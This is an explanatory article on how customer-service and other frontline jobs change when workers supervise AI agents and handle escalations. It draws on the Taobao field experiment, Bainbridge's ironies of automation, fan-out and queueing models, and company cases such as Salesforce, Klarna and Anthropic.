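# When frontline jobs become supervision of AI agents and handling of exceptions

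## What changes when a worker supervises an agent instead of doing the task?

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using tools such as databases, email or payment systems. Most agents now in use run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which responds to requests in ordinary language with text. In an agent, the model also chooses the next step. On that basis, OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* excludes simple chatbots and defines an agent as a system that manages a whole workflow, selects tools as it goes and can stop and hand control back to a person if it fails.

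Employers have begun to use AI agents in frontline jobs, which directly serve customers, patients or claimants or run daily operations, such as support representative, claims handler and dispatcher. The agent takes the routine cases. The employee who used to handle them now checks the agent's output and deals with exceptions, the cases the agent cannot or is not allowed to finish by itself. Handing an exception to a person is called escalation. The most direct evidence on how this division of labour works comes from one online support desk. Much of the rest comes from software developers and from older research on control rooms and cockpits, and applies only partly to frontline jobs.

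### One refund, handled twice

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment from August 2024 at the support desk of Taobao, the main online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. The experiment included 647 service workers and 680,676 chats. One chat in the paper's appendix concerns a customer who had paid 653 for a product and got only 598 back.

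Suppose first that a representative handles this complaint alone, under the process Taobao used before the agent. A rule-based chatbot sorts the complaint and passes it on. The representative reads it, opens the order, compares the payment with the refund and finds that the customer had not included a service fee in the refund request. The company's standard procedures, laid out as decision trees, specify the remedy. The representative refunds the remaining 55, asks the customer to check the balance and closes the chat. One person has done all the investigating, deciding and explaining, probably with two other chats open, since workers handled about three at once.

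In the actual chat, an agent first asked whether the customer wanted to know why a transaction had closed. The customer gave the two sums, and the agent apologized. The customer then sent a screenshot of the refund, and the agent replied with a stock message that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. After these three rounds, a worker took over, asked for the order number, found the fee and paid out the rest.

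The worker's role begins before their first message. During the agent's three rounds, the worker could watch on a dedicated screen and step in at any moment. Alibaba assigned every agent chat to a particular worker, who stayed responsible for completing it even if they never typed a word. From the fourth round, the worker did what representatives had always done, except that the customer had already heard that nothing was wrong. An employer could also require someone's consent before any money moves, and have someone read closed chats to find refunds the agent got wrong, though this chat had neither check.

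### Four duties in one job

These points of contact amount to four duties, which employers often combine in one job. The duties differ in what the worker sees and what they are accountable for afterwards.

| Duty | What the person sees | What the person decides | What the person answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving actions beforehand | A proposed action and the grounds supplied with it | Whether it goes ahead | That action, which could not happen without consent |
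| Checking finished work | Completed output, for all cases or a sample | Whether to accept, correct or reopen it | Errors left standing in the cases checked |
| Watching live activity | Several cases in progress, plus any alerts | Whether and when to step in | Noticing trouble in time |
| Resolving escalations | A half-finished case and its history | The remedy itself | The outcome for the customer |

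Approval is the most clearly defined of these. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, advises companies to let agents read data freely, to require one reviewer for low-risk changes, and to set a stricter standard for financial transactions, data deletion and messages to outsiders. Under that scheme, the missing 55 would wait for a person. A busy team might prefer a threshold. BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*, a summary of the OpenAI guide, mentions only large refunds as a reason to escalate. AWS also tells companies to log who made each decision, why and when. Its guidance allows a reviewer to approve a pattern once and let every matching action through afterwards. A representative who approves all small fee refunds this way is setting policy rather than judging each refund.

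The closest observation of how people check an agent's finished work comes from software. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers discussed checking output after the agent had finished more than any other form of oversight. One read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on knowing exactly how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. After a correction, the developer had to read everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts of the code while fixing the fault. Developers can usually check code before anyone depends on it, but on a support desk, the customer may have left with the wrong sum before anyone checks the closed chat.

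The same developers rarely watched their agents at work. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning unprompted, and they relied on rough cues such as an unusually long run. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is because the tasks were small, and an agent that finishes quickly leaves little to watch. Inattention does more harm in a support chat, where a customer is on the other end. Alibaba supplemented human monitoring with two algorithms. One tracked signs of frustration in each chat, and the other tracked whether the customer's request had drifted beyond what the agent could handle. Even so, workers took control of 12.3 percent of the agent's chats before either algorithm had raised an alert.

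The rest of the worker's job is handling escalations. In the 11,069 agent chats that Wang and colleagues analysed by type, 44.1 percent went to a worker because the request exceeded the agent's abilities and 8.6 percent because the customer had become frustrated or doubtful. The agent finished 35 percent without a handover. After the technical escalations, ratings and repeat contacts matched those of similar chats handled entirely by a person, though the whole chat, including the agent's part, took about a fifth longer. After the emotional escalations, ratings were 0.93 points lower on a five-point scale than in similar chats handled entirely by a person, and workers sent fewer messages. The researchers matched chats on the customer's opening mood and urgency, among other things, but some of the chats in which customers became frustrated or doubtful may have been harder in ways that the opening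 message didn't reveal. Even so, a worker who resolves an escalation has a different task from the one the customer first brought, because the agent's failed attempts are now part of it.

### Supervisory control, from autopilots to support desks

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automated process, monitors it and steps in when needed. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, traces the term to an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directives, and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. The report's simplest example is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the door. It mainly covers vehicles such as aircraft and ships, chemical and power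 plants, and robots and other factory machines.

*Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) is an MIT study of more than twenty companies, based largely on interviews with managers. It compares support representatives who now oversee a bot's conversations with machinists who once worked a mill by hand and later oversaw one run by a computer program. Armstrong and Shah date this pattern to the early autopilots of the 1950s.

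Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the experience to plan better. In *Automation*, Sheridan lists diagnosis as a separate step. Diagnosis was most of the work in the refund case, since the payment was simple once someone had found the fee.

The Taobao worker performs only part of that cycle. Alibaba had its workers monitor the agent and intervene, while the agent followed the company's procedures. Developers control more of the cycle. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers wrote standing instructions for their agents and drafted plans with the agents before work began. One developer called the instruction file "the most important asset". A representative who notices that the agent keeps missing service fees can correct each case but needs someone else to change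 the procedure. Studies of developers therefore probably overstate how much control a frontline supervisor has.

### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of what is wrong with such jobs is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. It is mainly about process plant operators, with some examples from the flight deck.

The argument starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and tries to remove that person from the system. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the operator may get little support in doing them. Most involve monitoring the automatic system or taking over when it goes wrong.

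Monitoring is the first part of the job to fail. Bainbridge cites vigilance research which found that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. The plant therefore needs alarms, and somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Operators also cannot verify the computer's decisions as they happen, because the company installed it to make those decisions better than they do. They can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable.

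Taking over from automation is difficult partly because skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate. After years of monitoring, a once-experienced operator can perform like a novice. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall best what they use often. The operator also lacks a feel for what the process is currently doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but an operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time. Operators also usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than an ordinary shift.

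Bainbridge concludes from this that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder, and that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely need to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. The first generation of supervisors relies on skills learned by doing the work, which later generations will not have.

The paper argues from earlier studies and a few anecdotes, and does not test its conclusion. But *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields that depend heavily on technology, found that the ironies remained even though systems had become faster and more reliable.

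How much of it applies to the refund desk? The leftover tasks do. Alibaba gave the agent standardised issues and left people the rest. The missing feel for the case applies as well, since the worker who took over had to ask for an order number three rounds into the conversation. But the premise that the system rarely fails did not hold at Taobao in 2024. Workers took over about 65 percent of the agent's chats, and fewer than 6 percent of all chats were of the kind the agent could handle, so nobody was short of practice. Bainbridge allowed for this: operators who face frequent alarms keep their experience. A more capable agent would bring the desk closer to the case Bainbridge feared, because each chat it finishes is one on which no worker practises. (Whether skills then decline in fact is an empirical matter, with its own studies.)

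### Where language-model agents depart from older automation

A plant operator usually has a target value and a tolerance, so a reading outside the band is visibly wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervisors of agents have no such definite standard, because the output is open-ended text or code that often has no single correct answer to check it against. For example, the agent's message in the refund chat was polite, followed the procedure, and may even have been true of the refund the customer had filed. A person had to look at the order to find the fault. The error was discovered because the customer persisted. If the customer had given up, it would have remained a silent defect, which is an error that no failed test or warning reveals.

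The number of acceptable answers varies with the work. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that a programming problem has thousands of solutions and that an agent left alone will switch between them, so that parts of a project no longer fit together. A refund has fewer acceptable answers because the sum owed has a right answer and the procedures limit the remedies, which leaves open mainly the wording and the order of questions. Some employers script even these. A technology company in the study by Armstrong and Shah used a language model to sort customers' inquiries but had a scripted bot send the same reply to every inquiry in a category, because the company could not predict what the model would write.

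An agent can produce plans, reasoning, tool calls and results faster than anyone can meaningfully review them, and Mitchell and colleagues add that the written reasoning may not reflect what drove the agent's actions. The volume is a bigger problem in software, where one request can change many files. The average Taobao chat had about seven rounds and 200 words, which a person can read in a minute. The load there comes from having several chats open at once and from the order records behind each of them.

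Armstrong and Shah see less of a break with the past. They regard the agents they observed as an incremental step from robotic process automation, in which scripted bots click through routine office tasks and a person handles the cases the script cannot. They accept that agents are more demanding to supervise, because agents can attempt work that nobody has codified in advance. This difference is relevant to Bainbridge's rule that "automatic systems should fail obviously". A script often stops when it reaches a case outside its rules, so the person knows there is something to fix. The Taobao agent, by contrast, sent a message that all was well when it reached a refund it could not interpret.

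## How far has this change gone?

Agents have changed the daily work of many software developers and some customer-service staff. In other frontline jobs, the evidence consists of a few company cases, and nobody has a reliable count of the people affected. Most of what follows comes from interviews with employers, one AI company's records of its own staff, and announcements by companies that had reasons to present the change as a success.

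### Interviews at large, established employers

The MIT study by Armstrong and Shah covers the most ordinary employers. Between 2023 and 2025, their working group conducted dozens of interviews at more than twenty companies in health care and life sciences, retail, manufacturing, and finance, insurance and real estate. It also met representatives of more than 50 organisations. Most were large incumbents, and few were technology startups. Google and the Siegel Family Endowment funded the work. The companies could comment on the findings but had no editorial control.

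Armstrong and Shah's main finding is that workers moved from carrying out tasks towards supervising them. Doctors edited draft replies to patients instead of writing their own. Lawyers checked clauses that a tool had pulled from a large set of documents. Armstrong and Shah do not count how many companies had support representatives overseeing a bot's conversations.

Only two of their fourteen early applications, in human resources and customer service, answer routine questions themselves and pass the harder ones to a person, as the Taobao agent did. Five of the tools draft something for a person to review, such as a message to a patient or part of an application for drug approval. Three help people write code or review legal documents. The other four answer questions from staff, including shop assistants and maintenance technicians. A shop assistant who looks up a product on a tablet has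 better information, but still serves the customer personally and does not supervise an AI agent.

Much of the list also describes what companies hoped for. One insurer received more than 300 proposals for using the technology in 2023 and chose about thirty to put into use. Another wanted the field staff who assess property risks to review information compiled by a tool instead of searching manuals for it. Armstrong and Shah present this as the company's vision for the job, and they say the new supervisory jobs in general would be needed if the applications succeeded.

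The managers interviewed for the study know what a job is supposed to involve but may not know how employees spend the day. AI agents came up only near the end of the research, mainly in software development, customer service and administration. Most of the supervision in the study was therefore checking text that a person had asked for, which is easier to keep track of than a series of actions by an agent. The companies had made no significant layoffs because of the technology. But Armstrong and Shah point out that large, old firms take years to reorganise, and that new competitors might organise the work differently from the start.

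### Anthropic's customers

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published a more recent study, *Working with AI*, in November 2026. It covers 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, ranging from AI startups to law firms, trucking companies and manufacturers more than a century old. Anthropic sells the product it was studying, and the study could not include companies that had tried Claude and given up, or had never bought it. According to *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026), the researchers chose the companies for range and do not present them as representative.

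Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles around it. 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese article about the study, reports that two-thirds of the companies hired fewer people because of AI. Nine cut back on outsourced work, including customer service, software development and legal work. Only two abolished jobs and laid people off.

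The outsourcing figure matters most for frontline jobs. If a company stops paying a call centre abroad and has its own staff oversee a bot, its payroll shows no job losses, although people elsewhere have lost work. Faisal reports that contractors, especially those abroad, were coming under pressure first. A study based on American employers' answers about their own employees can easily miss these contractors.

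Companies benefited more often than employees. Among the uses of AI with a clear benefit, 55 percent increased the company's output and 19 percent cut its costs, while 7 percent directly benefited employees. Only 1 percent gave employees more rest. These are shares of the uses that interviewees described, so they do not measure how much money or time was gained. Some employees also hid their gains. One executive found that staff would not tell the company AI was saving them ten hours a week, because they wanted to spend that time walking their dogs. Where employees hide what they have automated, managers will underestimate how far jobs have changed.

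Some of the reorganised roles involved making tools for frontline work, which is neither doing that work nor supervising it. A former airport operations manager used AI to build software for tracking vehicles, and a quality inspector at a chemical plant, who had no programming experience, built a program to monitor filtration rates. Law firms came closer to the supervisory pattern by having junior and senior lawyers review AI drafts together.

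Cawley (2026), in *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks*, quotes the study on moving people to work that AI cannot yet do. This approach deliberately builds jobs from the leftover tasks that Bainbridge warned about. It also has to change with each new model, since the work that AI can't do keeps shrinking.

### Anthropic's own staff

Anthropic has also measured the change among its own employees, who numbered more than 3,500 by October 2026. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) presents the company as a possible early indicator for the rest of the economy. The study uses employment records, logs of AI use, calendars, hiring scorecards and 17 interviews, according to 华尔街见闻's detailed Chinese account, *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*.

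In March 2026, Anthropic's agents worked more total hours than its employees for the first time, counting both agents that employees directed and agents that ran on their own. By August, the directed agents alone were working six hours for every employee hour. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026).

These ratios don't measure how much work the agents did. A developer who keeps six agents running all day reaches six to one however much or little the agents produce, and an hour of agent time may contain far more or far less work than an hour of human time. The ratios do show that a typical employee had more machine activity to keep track of than one person could produce by hand, even though the agents spent most of each session waiting for a person.

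The change was quick. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work to Claude. They used it constantly but steered it and checked its work, especially when the stakes were high. At that time, the company's coding agent took about 20 actions before it needed a person, up from about 10 six months earlier. Agent hours overtook human hours seven months after the survey.

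Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how much effort goes into managing the agents. They use the term "meta-work" for tasks such as writing standing instructions, building dashboards and setting one agent to review another. Between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, meta-work rose from 10 to 22 percent of employees' interactive Claude sessions. The infrastructure group had the highest share, at 29 percent (Hochstein, 2026, *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*).

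Some accounts present this figure as a share of working time. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, says employees spend about 22 percent of their time managing agents. But the percentage refers to Claude sessions, and employees also have meetings and other work. If sessions of equal length filled half the working week, 22 percent of them would take up 11 percent of the week. On the other hand, meta-work leaves out much ordinary supervision. A developer who asks an agent for a piece of code and then checks it is supervising, but the session would probably count as coding. The figure therefore tracks the growth of one kind of management work but doesn't measure what fraction of the job is now supervision.

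Some jobs outside engineering changed too. In spring 2026, a design team that wrote short text for Anthropic's website, including the greetings on Claude's home page, built a system that guided agents to write it. Supervising that work did not take enough time to be a job in itself. The team moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude, according to *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

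Anthropic's sales staff are the closest to frontline workers in the study. One account executive estimated that Claude had automated about a fifth of their routine work, such as drafting emails and updating customer records. Another employee said the time saved let them hold 30 percent more client meetings. These are personal estimates, but they point to a different outcome from Taobao's. Claude took over the paperwork but not the conversations with customers, so the employee spent more time with them.

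Few employers resemble Anthropic, whose employees build the agents they supervise and do much of their work in code. The company also has a commercial interest in the results. Bot Mutiny reports that outside researchers questioned the motives and framing of the study, which appeared shortly before an expected stock-market listing. This casts more doubt on the claim that other companies will follow than on the logged hours. The study is most useful as evidence of what happens when a company uses agents for nearly everything it can.

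Software developers elsewhere have moved in the same direction. In an analysis of about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. On GitHub, the main website for sharing code, the proportion of projects with signs of agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. The 20-hour average covers only people who had already chosen the tool, so it does not apply to developers in general, still less to dispatchers or claims handlers.

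### Four cases from frontline work

Companies usually announce how many conversations an agent handled or how many jobs it made unnecessary. They seldom describe what the remaining employees do, so it is hard to tell whether those jobs have changed or the department has only shrunk, as the Salesforce case illustrates.

Salesforce, a business-software company, sells AI customer-service agents and uses them on its own support desk. In a podcast interview in late summer 2025, its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said that the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 and that AI agents were handling about half of its conversations with customers. The company said that it no longer needed to fill every support vacancy and had moved hundreds of employees into sales and other departments. Those transfers account for only part of the reduction of about 4,000. It is not clear from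 the interview how many of the remaining 5,000 had become supervisors of AI agents.

In an early and widely repeated claim, the Swedish payments company Klarna said in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time representatives. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human when the assistant was not enough. It continued to automate routine chats, however, and by November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 representatives.

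In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. The union said that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August, the bank apologised and withdrew the cuts, admitting that it had not properly considered its needs when it declared the jobs redundant. The case is small but unusually informative, because the employees' side had both the knowledge and a forum to challenge the bank's account of call volumes. Without a union or a tribunal, the July announcement might have been the only public version of events.

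The fourth case comes from health care. Armstrong and Shah studied Mass General Brigham, an American hospital network, which tried two tools to reduce doctors' paperwork. One drafted replies to patients' messages for doctors and nurses to edit. The other turned a recording of a visit into a medical note, which the doctor then checked. This second tool changed the doctor's role less than it might seem, because doctors had already been reviewing notes that other people wrote from recordings. The network had sent the recordings to an outside office abroad, whose staff transcribed them and added billing codes. The AI tool was designed to replace those staff.

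The health-care applications that Armstrong and Shah say moved beyond the trial stage include note-writing and, at another hospital, summarising patient records for nurses changing shifts. Neither is much of an agent, since each produces a document for a professional to use. But they show that review can become a larger part of a frontline job without an agent dealing with the patient.

Of these four employers, only Mass General Brigham let researchers examine how the tools fitted into the work. The Taobao experiment went further by recording who took over each chat and when. Almost all the public information about the work at Salesforce and Klarna comes from the companies. Their figures are good evidence that agents handle a large volume of routine customer service, but weak evidence of what the remaining jobs are like.

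### What surveys and job figures measure

Representative surveys mostly measure whether people use AI. Armstrong and Shah cite Gallup polling from January 2026 in which about half of American workers said they did. A claims handler who asks a chatbot to reword a letter counts as a user, and so does one who spends the day approving an agent's decisions, so a high rate of use can exist alongside very few supervisory jobs. The MIT group also drew on a large survey of workers about AI and automation, but it dates from late 2023, before the companies in the study had begun to discuss agents. Neither source includes a count of frontline workers who supervise agents.

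Even accurate employment figures would miss many of the shifts from frontline work to supervising AI, because a representative who now oversees a bot usually has the same employer and job title as before. Armstrong and Shah found widespread use of generative AI in customer service but only a small change in employment. Job advertisements in the field had fallen, but the decline began a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so something other than chatbots must have started it, though they may have contributed later.

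## How much human work is left, and how many agents can one person supervise?

Klarna said that its assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats. Staffing depends on minutes of work, though, and the share of minutes handled can differ a good deal from the share of chats because AI agents mostly finish the short cases.

### Contacts and minutes

A hypothetical support desk receives 1,000 contacts a day. 700 are routine and take 5 minutes each, while 300 are hard and take 15. The desk needs 3,500 + 4,500 = 8,000 minutes of work a day, or 20 people if each spends 400 minutes of a shift on contacts. The company then adds an AI agent that resolves 90 percent of the routine contacts and 20 percent of the hard ones.

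| | Before the agent | After the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Routine contacts left for people | 700 | 70 |
| Hard contacts left for people | 300 | 240 |
| All contacts left for people | 1,000 | 310 |
| Minutes of work | 8,000 | 3,950 |
| Average minutes per contact | 8 | 12.7 |

Contacts fall by 69 percent, but labour falls by only 51 percent. The average time per contact rises because hard contacts have gone from 30 to 77 percent of what representatives handle, even though no single case has become harder. Representatives also have fewer easy cases to give them a rest between difficult ones. If the agent had resolved the same share of easy and hard contacts, the average would have stayed at 8 minutes. A manager who cut staff in line with contacts, from 20 people to 6, would have 2,400 minutes of capacity for 3,950 minutes of work.

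The real average would probably be higher than 12.7 minutes, because the 70 routine contacts that the agent can't resolve are unlikely to be typical. They may involve a missing document or a complaint that fits no category. If they took 10 minutes each instead of 5, the labour saving would drop to 46 percent.

Checking the agent's work also takes time. Spending one minute reviewing each of the 690 resolved contacts brings the total to 4,640 minutes and cuts the saving from 51 to 42 percent. If each review took 5.9 minutes, the agent would save no labour. Reviewing one case in ten would take only 69 minutes a day but would leave the other 621 unchecked.

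Once an agent handles most of the routine contacts, further savings must come from the hard ones. Resolving the last 70 routine contacts would free 350 minutes, while raising the agent's success rate on hard contacts from 20 to 40 percent would free 900 minutes by removing only 60 contacts. The Taobao desk was at a much earlier stage, since its agent could have finished at most about 2 percent of all chats by itself.

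### What a person needs at the handover

Whoever takes over an escalated contact must first find out what has already happened, which the calculation so far leaves out. *Fan-out*, a 2004 study by Olsen and Wood of people directing simulated search robots, divides the time a person spends on each robot into four parts: deciding which robot needs attention, recalling or working out what it was doing, solving its problem and giving it a command. Ordinary desktop software mostly involves only the last two. Olsen and Wood expected the first two, which supervision adds, to take longer as the number of robots and the variety of their situations grew.

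In the Taobao refund, a better handover would have included the order number, the two sums, everything the agent had told the customer and why it had stopped. It would also have listed any action the agent had taken, because a worker who doesn't know whether a refund has gone out may pay it twice.

The agent can write a summary, which saves reading time but may repeat the agent's mistake. In the refund chat, the agent might well have described a successful refund and a customer who disputed it, so the worker would have started by looking for the wrong problem. A link to the order and payment records next to the summary would let the worker check it. Catching up takes time even with good records. If it takes two minutes for each of the 310 contacts at the invented desk, it adds 620 minutes and reduces the labour saving, after reviews, from 42 to 34 percent.

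A person with several requests open also needs to know which is urgent. An Anthropic engineer quoted by Hochstein compared the agents to children who announce "I need my juice box opened" with as much alarm as a child with a bleeding finger. Some staff there had built an agent to sort other agents' requests. Hochstein relates the problem to earlier research on teamwork between people and machines, which held that an automated partner needs some model of what the people around it are doing. Without one, an agent cannot judge whether its question is worth an interruption.

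### When an agent should escalate

A simple rule compares two costs. Let *p* be the chance that the agent gets a case wrong, *L* the loss if it does, and *c* the cost of having a person handle the case instead. The agent should escalate when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

If a person's time on the case costs $10 and a mistake costs $100, the agent should escalate when its chance of error is above 10 percent. If the mistake is a payment to the wrong account that costs $1,000 to fix, the threshold falls to 1 percent. (Strictly, *p* should be the agent's error rate minus the person's, because people make mistakes too.) So it makes sense to set separate thresholds for different actions, as in the OpenAI guide's example of large refunds.

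The weak point is *p*, because the agent's estimate of how likely it is to be wrong may be inaccurate. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists misstated confidence among the ways language models are unreliable. If an agent is 99 percent confident in a wrong answer, a threshold based on its confidence will not catch the case. An employer can add triggers that don't rely on the agent's own estimate, such as the sum involved, a second failed attempt or the customer's request for a person. Alibaba's two alert algorithms were triggers of this kind.

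Escalating too often wastes the labour the agent was meant to save. Suppose a more cautious setting sends people another 100 routine contacts, of which the agent would have got two wrong. At five minutes per contact, people spend 500 minutes preventing two errors, or more than four hours per error. That may be reasonable if the errors are wrong payments, but it is hard to defend if they are clumsy replies.

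Late escalation wastes the customer's time and may leave the worker with fewer remedies, since some actions cannot be undone. It may help explain the low ratings after emotional escalations at Taobao. Managers are likely to notice excess escalations more readily than late ones, because excess escalations show up in the staffing budget, while a customer who gives up after a wrong answer may be recorded as a contact the AI agent resolved.

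### The fan-out formula

Researchers who study people and robots have a measure for how many machines one person can run, called fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from neglect time, which is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. The other ingredient is interaction time, how long a person needs to get the robot working properly again. (Olsen and Goodrich prefer "interaction effort", because much of the work is thinking, which is hard to time.)

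One robot takes up this fraction of a person's time:

interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time).

The number of robots that would fill all of the person's time is the inverse:

agents per person = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Suppose an agent can work for 20 minutes before it needs 5 minutes of a supervisor's attention. In those 20 minutes, the supervisor can spend 5 minutes on each of four other agents and return to the first just as it needs help again. The supervisor can therefore run 20/5 + 1 = 5 agents.

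The "+ 1" is the agent the supervisor is currently dealing with. Olsen and Wood point out that some machines keep working while a person attends to them, as a car does when someone steers it, and others stop. An agent waiting for an answer has stopped, so a supervisor with five such agents has only four working at once.

The supervisor also needs time to regain context. If catching up takes 3 minutes before each 5-minute interaction, every visit takes 8 minutes and the limit becomes 20/8 + 1 = 3.5 agents. With five agents, a full round would take 40 minutes, and each agent would spend 12 of them waiting for the supervisor.

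*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) makes this sort of correction for operators of uncrewed aircraft. Slides about the study for an MIT course (Corbin, Kunzi and Yue, 2009, *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV’s*) explain that an aircraft waits while the operator deals with others, becomes aware of its new situation, and solves its problem. Cummings and Mitchell found that the wait for awareness alone reduced an operator's capacity by 36 percent compared with a model without waits, even in a highly automated system where the operator dealt only with exceptions. A representative who takes only escalations is in a similar position, since each case is new to them.

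Measured limits differ widely between tasks. In a search-and-rescue exercise, *Plan or not* (2014) puts fan-out, the number of robots one person can control at once, at 1.66 for robots that could not plan and 2.30 for robots that could. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports Olsen and Wood's finding that results stopped improving much beyond about 8 simulated robots. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work that put the limit between 8 and 12. An employer can't use any of these figures to decide how many agents a claims handler should supervise.

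Running several machines at once can also lower the quality of the work. *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) describes a test in which one person guided four robots in parallel as they moved objects in cluttered spaces. With a five-minute limit per run, 20 scenes took at most 25 minutes of the operator's time. Running them one at a time would have taken up to 100 minutes. But the system waited 15 seconds on average for human input, and the robots succeeded slightly less often.

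Neglect time is also easy to misjudge. Olsen and Goodrich note that a designer can lengthen it just by making the robot slower. Olsen and Wood first measured it by leaving robots alone until they got stuck. The results were far too high because, in practice, people stepped in when they saw trouble coming and gave the robots only short errands, not trusting them with long ones. Those robots stopped at obstacles, but a language-model agent may carry on after a mistake. An employer who measures the time until the agent asks for help will then record a long, successful run, even though the neglect time ended at the mistake.

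### Why delays climb before a supervisor is fully busy

The five-agent calculation assumes that the agents need help in turn, at regular intervals, but real requests bunch together. Suppose an agent still works for an average of 20 minutes before needing help, and the supervisor still takes an average of 5 minutes to give it, but both times vary at random. (In the standard model, both follow an exponential distribution, with many short times and a few long ones.) The supervisor is then busy only 80 percent of the time, yet an agent that needs help waits about 6 minutes for attention, and an average of 3.2 agents are working instead of 4. With eight agents, the supervisor is busy 97 percent of the time and the wait rises to 16 minutes. An average of only 3.9 agents are working, so the three extra agents add less than one agent's worth of work.

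Delays can be much worse on a support desk, because new customers keep arriving however many are already waiting. In the simplest queueing model, with one supervisor and random arrival and handling times, the average wait is

handling time × *u* / (1 − *u*),

where *u* is the fraction of the supervisor's time in use. With a handling time of 10 minutes, the waits are:

| Supervisor's time in use | Average wait before help starts |
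|---|---|
| 50% | 10 minutes |
| 80% | 40 minutes |
| 90% | 90 minutes |
| 95% | 190 minutes |

Supervisors can't save idle time for later, so they can clear a backlog only in the free time that follows it. A supervisor who is busy 95 percent of the time has very little free time. Going from 90 to 95 percent busy lets the supervisor handle about 6 percent more cases but more than doubles how long cases wait.

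If ten supervisors share one queue instead of keeping separate queues, and each is busy 90 percent of the time, the average wait falls from 90 minutes to about 7, because one of the ten is usually about to finish. But they will more often get cases they know nothing about. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, a NASA paper, examines the same arrangement for remotely piloted aircraft, where a team of pilots shares a fleet and must switch between aircraft and tasks. Alibaba assigned each agent chat to one worker, which kept the history with one person but gave up the shorter waits of a shared queue.

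The invented desk needs 4,640 minutes a day for escalations and reviews. Twelve people provide 4,800, so they would be busy 97 percent of the time. The desk can still work if they always take escalations first, because customers are waiting on those and closed cases can be reviewed later. Escalations then fill 82 percent of their time, and they review closed cases in the gaps. On a busy day, however, escalations fill the gaps too, and reviews are skipped or become too short to matter. Reid and colleagues name a similar failure, oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene, as a risk of systems with many agents.

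### Idle agents and unread output at Anthropic

Anthropic's study of its own workforce provides a rough test of these models. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that agents spent 80 percent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. If each agent works for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, as in the example above, a supervisor would have to run about 20 agents at once for them to wait that much.

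It is possible that few employees were so overloaded, though. An agent also waits a long time when an engineer starts just one and then goes to a two-hour meeting, and the median employee spent 20 percent more time in meetings than a year before. Hochstein observes that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle coding agent does its user little harm, but when an agent on a support desk is waiting for a person, a customer is usually waiting too.

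The ratio of six agent hours to each employee hour also depends on how waiting is counted. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* counts the time the model spends generating text and using tools as agent hours but excludes waits of more than 30 minutes, so shorter waits may have inflated the total. It calculates employee hours by multiplying the number of staff by 40 hours a week.

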